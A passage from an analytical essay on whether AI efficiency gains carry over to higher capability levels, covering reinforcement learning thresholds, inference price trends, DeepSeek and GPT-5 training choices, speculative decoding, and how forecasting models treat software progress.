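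None of the 90 runs where the switch was rarest learned it. Training reduced how often the switch occurred by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times the compute, 15 of 20 runs in the most promising of these cases learned the switch. So in this case, more compute could overcome the threshold. The number 35 applies only to these puzzles and this training recipe, and the largest model had just 85 million parameters.

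Larger models stall in much the same way. *POPE* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters stops making progress on problems the model almost never solves, even with large batches or longer runs. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a task that its starting model never solved. The success rate stayed at zero for all four, including two that ran about five times longer. All four succeeded on an easier version that the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

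Partial credit can help a model learn tasks that it initially never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training failed when only programs that passed every test were rewarded, because none did. Training succeeded when the reward was first based on the share of tests passed and then switched to the stricter standard. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, so a shorter trial would have looked like a failure.

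A researcher who tries reinforcement learning on a weak model may therefore find it useless and miss what it would do for a strong one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of written-out analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning too early produced little improvement.

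As a result, for the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. The longer it had been pretrained, the faster it improved under reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that reasoning training is worth more on stronger models, at least up to that size. It doesn't mean that the gain extends to harder tasks, because a hard enough task puts even a strong model back below the threshold.

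### How much can more attempts do?

Longer thinking and repeated attempts have a similar limit. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the best way to use extra inference compute depends on how hard the question is. Adapting the method to each question was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and picking the best. Extra thinking also let a small model beat one 14 times larger with the same total compute, but this result was for problems where the small model already had some success.

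In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 by generating many candidate steps and using another model to judge them. A model with 3 billion parameters also beat the 405-billion-parameter model on the harder AIME problems. The best method again varied with the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. Both tests consist of problems with short, definite answers.

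If one attempt succeeds with probability p and a program can check the answers, solving the problem takes 1/p attempts on average. Harder problems have a lower p, so they take more attempts. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected attempts | Expected compute (FLOP) | If each attempt becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
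| 1% | 100 | 10^17 | 10^16 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10^20 | 10^19 |
| 0 | no number is enough | – | – |

Using less compute per attempt reduces total compute by the same factor in each of the first three rows. Even then, the problem in the third row takes 5,000 times as much compute as the easy one took before the reduction. Raising the chance of solving the harder problem from 0.001% to 1% would cut the compute it needs a thousandfold.

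Checking also gets harder. If only 0.01% of answers are right and a checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, it will accept about ten wrong answers for each right one.

An average success rate can hide how many problems a model almost never solves. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that a Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of its attempts. If it had that chance on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved all of them given 1,024 attempts at each. It solved only 34%, so most of the problems must have been far harder for it than the average suggests.

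Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning helps with such problems or only makes a model more reliable on those it can already solve. After training on mathematics, the same Qwen model solved 51% of the BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, and its success rate per attempt rose to 9.9%. But the most common result in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics, was that training raised the success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Training had made the model favour certain strategies over others that some problems needed.

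*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the gain from training to finishing answers and to reliability. The paper looked for steps in the trained model's successful solutions that were missing from the original model's failed ones. In a random sample, a human reader confirmed ten such steps, nine of which appeared in the original model's other attempts. A step that appears in only one of many attempts may be too rare to be useful, so making it common can be a real improvement. It can also make it affordable to solve a problem that was previously solvable only in theory.

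The chess experiments suggest the effect of reinforcement learning changes with difficulty. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. In the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly changed. Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining was often a better way to raise that share.

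## Does a falling price at one level bring down the price of the next?

Because reasoning models use more compute on every answer, cheaper training doesn't guarantee cheaper use.

People who track AI prices measure three things. The price per token is what a company charges for a fixed amount of text. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. The cost of running the best model refers to whichever model is strongest at the time, so it covers a higher capability level each year. Any of these can rise while another falls.

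### Tokens and tasks

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $2.50 per million but uses 40,000 tokens of reasoning. The price per token has fallen by 75%, but an answer now costs 10 cents instead of 2.

Whether the newer model is a bad deal depends on how often each model is right. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the expected cost of one correct solution. If checking an answer costs nothing, the expected cost is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The success rates below are invented.

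| Question | Older model's success rate | Cost per correct answer | Newer model's success rate | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2.2 cents | 99% | 10.1 cents |
| Medium | 20% | 10 cents | 90% | 11.1 cents |
| Hard | 1% | $2.00 | 50% | 20 cents |

Customers with easy questions can keep using the older model, so the new release makes hard questions ten times cheaper to answer without changing the price of easy ones. *Cost-of-Pass* reports a similar division among real models. Small models were cheapest for basic quantitative problems, while reasoning models were cheapest for complex ones despite their higher price per token.

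A task can also get cheaper even when each token costs more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

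### Price falls by capability level

The best-known figures come from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. For each score on six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a line to successive record-low prices, much as Scher did with training compute. Prices fell by 9x to 900x per year, with a median of 50x. The table shows the first and last prices per million tokens in three of these series.

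| Level | First price | Last price | Prices in the series | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (68%) | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 6 | 9x |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (33%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 6 | 40x |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 4 | 900x |

On GPQA, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell at a faster yearly rate than the price of GPT-4's lower level because its series is so short. Both series end with the same model, Phi-4, but the price of GPT-4o's level fell 63-fold in seven months, while the price of GPT-4's level fell 313-fold in 21 months. The difference in yearly rates therefore doesn't show that prices fall faster at higher levels, or that savings at one level lead to larger savings at the next.

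The price data for levels that models reached later is also more recent. When Epoch AI left out prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, and rates rose overall even at levels that models had reached earlier. Some of the apparent difference between levels is therefore due to the years the data covers.

Comparing levels over the same months avoids this problem. The next table uses the same data to show the lowest price per million tokens at three scores on GPQA Diamond.

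| Score | End of 2023 | End of June 2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $15.00 | $0.13 | $0.12 |
| 50% | $15.00 | $6.00 | $0.12 |
| 56% | not reached | $6.00 | $0.48 |

In the first half of 2024, the price of the 33% level fell 115-fold, while the price of the 50% level fell only 2.5-fold. In the second half, the price of the 50% level fell 50-fold and the price of the 33% level hardly changed, so over the whole year the two prices fell by similar factors. The large fall at the 50% level came only when a small, cheap model could answer the harder questions.

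Record-setting models also became cheaper. The four in this part of the data launched at $37.50, $15, $7.50 and $6, so some savings must have extended to levels no earlier model had reached. But between March 2023 and June 2024, the price of the record holder fell about sixfold, compared with almost 290-fold for GPT-4's level of performance. The scores are uncertain by around three percentage points, so the records of 50%, 53% and 56% barely differ. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, whose long answers make token prices misleading, and those models soon made the best performance more expensive.

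A cheaper model may lower the price of some abilities and not others. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $7.50 and, two months later, GPT-4o mini at $0.26. The two models tie on MATH-500 and MATH level 5 in Epoch AI's data, so the price of that mathematical ability had dropped 29-fold. But GPT-4o mini scored below 50% on GPQA Diamond, and no model at GPT-4o mini's price matched GPT-4o on that benchmark until December.

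Later data again suggest faster falls at higher levels. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the effect of how many tokens each model used, changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell 31x a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x a year in the lowest. They suggest distillation or mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest choice at higher scores, while ordinary designs were cheapest at the lowest. That saving would apply mainly at high levels, although the series for those levels still begin only once some model has reached them.

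Other measurements show prices falling more slowly at higher levels. Gundlach and colleagues cite yearly falls from *Cost-of-Pass* of 24.5x on MATH-500 but only 3.2x on the harder AIME. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These half-lives are less relevant here because the models in each market tier improve, so a tier isn't a fixed capability level. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that prices reliably fall faster at higher levels.

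### The best model has become dearer to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on Mock AIME, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, is 4.7 a year, but the data are so sparse that the cost may not have fallen at all.

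Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. That range is rough, since only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

The cost of matching an older model can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. Suppose that over a year, matching last year's best model becomes five times cheaper, while the new best model costs three times as much to run as last year's best did. The new model then costs 15 times as much to run as a model that now matches the old one. A forecaster who looked only at the old level would have wrongly predicted that the best model would become cheaper to run.

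The cost of the best model can rise even when savings at lower levels also apply at higher ones. *The Price of Progress* gives an illustration in which inference becomes ten times cheaper, but raising performance by 1% takes 100 times as much inference. The cost of the best model then rises tenfold. Without the cheaper inference, it would have risen a hundredfold, so the saving applies in full at the new level, but the increase in inference outweighs it.

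How much progress required higher spending depends on the test. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running a test fixed, the yearly improvement they measured among the most cost-efficient models dropped by about half on GPQA Diamond but by only about 15% on Mock AIME. A model that cost $0.10 to run through Mock AIME could do about as well as one from three months earlier that cost $1.00. These are correlations, but they suggest that cheap models matched the best models' earlier scores much sooner in competition mathematics than on science questions.

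### A price index for the whole market

Tracking the cheapest model at each score says little about what most models cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built an index from 21,024 list prices for text and code models. The method resembles the one economists use for computers, and estimates the price p of a model in a given month as

log p = α + β · θ + δ

Here θ is the model's capability, estimated from many benchmarks, β is the extra price for more capability, and δ is the effect of the month on price. If δ falls, customers pay less per token for a model of the same capability.

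From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, and the whole decline came from the release of better models at similar prices. An index that tracked each model's own price fell by only 7% a year.

Zhu estimated β separately for overlapping 13-month periods and found that it fell from 0.80 to 0.44. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much per token in the first period and about 1.6 times as much in the last. So token prices fell further for more capable models, at least within the range of capabilities on sale. This is better evidence of savings at higher levels than a comparison of short series, because it uses models of many capabilities from the same months.

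The index has serious limits. It uses list prices, so it misses discounts, and it gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test for changes over time showed patterns that might come from test questions leaking into training data. Without those six, the yearly fall shrank to about 30%, and under two of his three statistical treatments the result was compatible with no fall.

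The decline wasn't steady either. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Projecting a 40% yearly fall assumes that there will be more such releases.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. His token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set price records in Emberson and Roodman's data set. Emberson and Roodman estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13x a year since 2023, a figure that Epoch AI's newsletter featured in September 2026. Because Zhu's data were so limited, his failure to find a decline is weak evidence against their estimate.

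### Will high running costs persist?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the cost of running the best agents is growing along with their abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours the task takes a human. If that length and the cost of the task both triple in a year, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. If the cost grows faster than the length, the newest abilities become less affordable.

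Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every task. He thinks more training is an expensive substitute for those longer outputs. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the improvement from thinking would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

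Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the second calculation rests on a few points from a chart without numbers on its compute axis. Better training methods can also make the slope much steeper. Epoch's main objection was that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when released. Once a model reaches a level, the cost of that level falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. If the first AI system able to do a job does it for $50,000, the price could fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

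This is a good answer to the worry that any particular ability will stay expensive, but it doesn't show that the next ability will start out cheaper. A harder job might also cost $50,000 at first, or $150,000, since according to the reply, harder tasks often need more steps and therefore cost a lot to run. Every level can become cheap within a few years while customers who want the newest one keep paying high prices.

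Epoch AI also gives reasons why prices might fall more slowly in future. Models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks probably overstate their ability, so part of the measured 5x to 10x fall may not apply to real work.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising bills don't make automation less affordable. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates larger tasks from heavier use of compute on the same task. Suppose an AI system does a task for $3 that would cost $100 to have a person do. If a later system does $1,000 worth of work for $30, the bill is ten times higher, but the AI still costs 3% as much as a person. That is roughly the ratio Redwood Research reports for tasks that the best models complete half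 the time, and it hasn't risen as the models improved.

Task length can't explain the rising costs in *The Price of Progress*, however, because the benchmark questions stayed the same and the record-setting models still cost more to run on them. Longer thinking or larger models must account for the increase. At the 3% ratio, AI costs could rise a lot before exceeding the cost of human labour, but if AI succeeds at a task only half the time, somebody still needs to check the result.

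### Technical savings, margins and competition

Prices can also fall without any improvement in technology. If a company charges $10 for tokens that cost $2 to produce, a rival can force the price down to $2. That fivefold fall can happen only once, unless investors subsidise losses. It may also have no effect on the price of the next capability level, because the first company to reach that level has no rival there yet.

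Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The table shows yearly price falls for the most cost-efficient models.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
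| Open-weight models, without hardware savings | 3.2x | 3.3x |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the factor attributed to competition, about 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on Mock AIME. The remaining factor of about 3 is the estimate for better algorithms, including better data and distillation. This estimate has wide error margins and covers only the models that offered the best value. For all open-weight models together, the corresponding figure on GPQA Diamond is 0.85x, which means no measurable progress.

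The hardware adjustment is uncertain too. The researchers assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but Epoch AI, which they cite for this, reported a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. With that correction, the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond would be about 3.5x. But counting operations can miss improvements in memory and in communication between chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for raw compute. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, part of the 3x came from hardware, and that part is more likely to apply at every capability level.

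A model can even become cheaper to use because more was spent on training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists distillation and overtraining (training a small model on far more text than usual) among the reasons raw prices fall faster than algorithms improve. It cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The extra training is often worth the money for a model with millions of users. But someone who saw only the tenfold lower price could wrongly conclude that the capability level had become easier to reach.

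Companies rarely publish what their tokens cost to produce, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from margins or subsidies. Epoch AI considered shrinking margins as a possible cause but found no clear evidence of them. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused a sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, because the prices of open-weight models in that range didn't drop in the same way.

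Companies also set very different prices for different parts of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI widened the price gap between its most expensive and cheapest models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1 in a single announcement. A chip shortage could widen such gaps further, since Epoch AI expects it would raise the price of access to the best models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones.

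## Do developers turn savings into more capable models?

A better training method raises the best available capability only if a developer uses it to build a stronger model. Developers may choose not to spend the money and chips to do this, even when it is technically possible to get the same saving at a higher capability level. Evidence about their spending can therefore easily be mistaken for evidence about what the technology allows.

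### A large developer and a small one

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget.

Suppose only three capability levels matter. Level A costs $10 million to reach, level B $100 million and level C $1 billion. A small developer with $10 million can reach A, and a large one with $100 million can reach B. New methods then cut the cost of A and B tenfold, so the small developer can reach B. The large developer can reach C, which nobody has reached yet, only if the same methods also cut the cost of C at least tenfold.

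| Saving at level C | New cost of level C | Small developer reaches | Large developer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | $100 million | B | C |
| 2x | $500 million | B | B, unless it spends five times as much |
| None | $1 billion | B | B, unless it spends ten times as much |

The access effect is the same in all three rows, but only the first has a performance effect for the large developer. In Pilz and colleagues' notation, a compute budget b yields performance f(b), and progress means that f(b) rises over time for the same b. Their argument holds only if f(b) rises at the largest budgets as well as at small ones. The saving can differ between capability levels, but it has to be large enough to bring better performance within the leader's budget.

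They do consider cases where the performance effect weakens. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further savings mostly help smaller developers catch up. A saving that applies only up to the current frontier would have the same result, even if much better models were possible in principle.

The basic model also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A budget that grows twentyfold can keep a leader ahead even if savings at lower capability levels don't extend to higher ones. Leaders also keep methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. In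 *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter article on the same work, Heim and Pilz suggest that leaders may advance faster than others catch up. That could well happen, but it wouldn't prove that the savings extended to higher levels, because larger budgets and secret methods could also explain it.

### Are the gains "entirely devoted" to smarter models?

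Amodei goes further, writing that gains in cost efficiency are "entirely devoted to training smarter models", with spending limited only by how much money a company has. He argues that companies spend more on training when methods improve, because more intelligent systems are so valuable.

Competition gives developers a reason to spend their savings on more capable models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that open models small enough for a personal computer are less than a year behind the frontier. A company that stopped improving its models would soon have little to sell that customers couldn't run themselves, so developers have to build better models or offer better services.

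Training budgets have grown, but that doesn't show whether the next level of capability has become cheaper to reach. Companies might be spending more because better methods have lowered its cost, or because they want it even though it costs as much as ever.

Amodei's "entirely" is also too strong. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that leading American companies also use efficiency gains to make smaller models, citing Claude 3.5 Haiku from Amodei's own company. Amodei describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Another large share of compute goes to research. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for serving customers or training the models it released. Those experiments may lead to smarter models later, so they loosely fit Amodei's argument, but much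 of each year's saving doesn't go straight into a bigger training run.

### What DeepSeek-V3 saved

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented recent case of a large saving. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its full training at 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA H800s, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. Josephson compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100. V3 performed about as well as the Llama model or better.

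Most of this gap probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. With similar amounts of training text, Llama would therefore need nearly ten times as much computation.

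Two other changes save memory more than operations. V3 stores a compressed record of the text it has already processed, which takes 70 kilobytes per token instead of Llama's 516. It also does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek tested the 8-bit method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3, and accuracy fell by less than 0.25%.

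Some people doubted the reported cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to estimate the training time and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. So the reported hours are plausible for a model of this size trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Outsiders can confirm the model's size, but as Amodei notes, they can't confirm the number of tokens.

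Llama 3.1 405B was an expensive way to reach its level, so the elevenfold gap doesn't mean that methods improved elevenfold. Amodei compares V3 with the best American models instead. If costs fall about 4x a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time V3 was released. He judges V3 to be worse than that by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so it would be normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than Sonnet. Both factors are his guesses, and he didn't disclose exactly what Sonnet cost.

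### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek had already used savings once to build a more capable model. It developed the expert design and compressed memory for V2, which used 21 billion parameters per token, and then reused them in V3, which does about 60% more calculation per token.

After V3, DeepSeek first spent more on reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model the same size as V3 in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. This makes long texts much cheaper to process. DeepSeek also raised post-training spending from about 0.2% of the pretraining cost for V3 to more than 10% for V3.2. The V3 figure excludes the cost of training R1, the model whose reasoning V3 learned from. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5.

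*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces the next generation, which has one model smaller than V3.2, called Flash, and one larger, called Pro. The table compares all three before post-training. Compute is approximated as six operations per parameter per token.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | at least 15.7 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
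| Training compute (FLOP) | at least 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Simple-QA verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

Flash took roughly 30% less compute than V3.2 and scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks DeepSeek reports. Pro took almost three times as much compute as V3.2 and scored higher on 21. DeepSeek therefore used its improvements both to reach an existing level with less compute and to reach a higher one. This is roughly what one would expect from a developer with a growing budget under Pilz and colleagues' model.

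Nobody has trained a model as good as Pro with V3's methods, so we don't know how much the new methods saved at that level. Pro's large lead in factual knowledge may come mostly from its size. Both V4 models used Muon, the optimiser whose advantage seemed to shrink in some small experiments. DeepSeek evidently expected the gain to last, since Pro's training run was about 200 times as large as NVIDIA's tests of Muon, but we can't tell from that choice how much Muon saved.

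V4-Pro also didn't advance the industry's frontier. It reached a level of capability that was new for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek estimates that the model's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best closed models.

Money may not be what limits DeepSeek. Sanderson and colleagues quote its chief executive saying the problem was export bans on advanced chips. Amodei argues that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American rivals. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had. If that report is right, DeepSeek could have attempted a larger run in 2024, although it also needed chips for research and for serving customers.

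### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI chose to expand post-training on a smaller model. Earlier GPT models were roughly 100 times larger than their predecessors, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

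In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow tested whether larger pretraining runs had stopped working. He took eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, released within eight months of one another, and fitted their scores against pretraining compute. He then extrapolated to GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted or slightly better. The larger run had still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

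Commercial disappointment with GPT-4.5 may also have influenced the decision. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. A developer in that position has good reason to spend its next dollar on training for coding, even if a larger pretraining run would also help.

GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor and was more capable, so each new level of capability does not have to cost more to reach. But this comparison leaves out the experiments OpenAI ran to develop GPT-5 and any contribution from larger models it had already trained.

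The saving may also have been unusually easy to find. In January 2025, Amodei said reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, but he expected this to be temporary. Epoch AI likewise predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A new kind of training can reduce the cost of the next capability level until developers have scaled it up too.

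### Drafting text for a larger model

Cheap models can also directly help build or run stronger ones. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With the right acceptance rule, the output is statistically the same as if the large model had written everything.

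If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, each check produces on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. The table gives the results for drafts of four tokens.

| Chance of accepting each token | Tokens produced per check | Large model's calculation per token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 1.5x |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.6x |
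| 20% | 1.2 | 4.0x |

The last column compares speculative decoding with ordinary generation, where the large model does one token's worth of calculation for each token it produces. Speculative decoding uses more calculation because the large model also processes tokens it then rejects. It saves time because, when a model generates one token at a time, the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

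DeepSeek-V3 uses a close relative of this method, with a small extra layer in place of a separate model. The layer drafts one token ahead, and Zhao and colleagues report that V3 accepts 80% to 90% of its guesses. The formula then gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per check, which fits their finding that V3 writes 1.8 times as fast. However, the total output of their chips falls slightly. Faster writing also helps train reasoning models, because reinforcement learning requires huge numbers of attempts. But developers still have to train the large model first, and the speedup shrinks on harder text, where a small model guesses the large model's choices less often.

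### Writing training examples

Weaker models can also generate training data for stronger ones. In 2024, Bansal and colleagues argued that, for the same amount of compute, many solutions from a weaker model can be better training data than fewer solutions from a stronger one.

A model with a third of a larger model's parameters can make three attempts at a problem with the compute the larger model uses for one. Suppose the smaller model solves a problem 10% of the time and the larger model 20%. Three attempts by the smaller model succeed at least once 27% of the time, so it is the better source of correct answers. On a harder problem, the smaller model might succeed 0.1% of the time and the larger one 5%. Three attempts then give only a 0.3% chance of success, and the smaller model is almost useless. The smaller model therefore saves compute only on problems it can sometimes solve, and only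 if there is a reliable way to pick out its correct answers.

DeepSeek gets around part of this limit by using specialists. For V3.2, it trained separate versions of the same base model for fields such as mathematics, programming and search, then used their answers to train one general model. The general model was only marginally worse than each specialist in that specialist's field, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for tool-use tasks. Each specialist is narrower than the final model but at least as strong in its own field, and training it takes a lot of compute.

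### Doing research and engineering

AI systems can also do some of the work of building their successors. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as human labour, which suggests a large saving before counting the cost of checking the AI's work and redoing what fails.

Free labour would reduce a project's total cost only by labour's share of it. Suppose a project spends $20 million on staff and $80 million on compute. If AI did all the staff's work for 3% of what the staff cost, the project would cost $80.6 million instead of $100 million. If the next capability level took ten times as much compute but the same staff, the same saving would cut the total by only about 2%.

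AI researchers could save far more by finding better training methods, but they would still need compute to test them. DeepSeek tests each new technique extensively on small models, makes a few adjustments at large scale, and then combines everything in one full run. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI can do such research, the companies with the best models and the most chips can deploy more and better automated researchers, so the savings may go mainly to developers that are already ahead.

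## How should forecasts use efficiency trends?

Forecasters usually estimate how fast training compute will grow, multiply that by a yearly rate of software progress taken from an efficiency trend, and then estimate what AI could do with the resulting effective compute.

### One rate for every level

Tom Davidson's takeoff model is an influential early example. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the small forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains that Davidson's model splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Davidson's model represents all algorithmic progress as a multiplier of this kind, which is the same for small and large runs. It therefore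 assumes full upward transfer, meaning that software progress that reduces the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks also reduces the compute needed to automate all of them by the same factor.

Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took its rate of efficiency improvement, about 2.5x a year, from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers. It then adjusted the rate for the difference between image recognition and far more powerful systems, and capped the total gain. Neither correction allows for efficiency gains that differ between capability levels.

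In the AI Futures Project's own, more detailed model, the rate of software progress changes over time because progress depends on researchers, AI labour and experiments, and gets harder as it goes on. But the rate still doesn't depend on the capability level. In a 2026 update, the group measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and software research currently adds a constant number of points a year at any given amount of compute. The group admits that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

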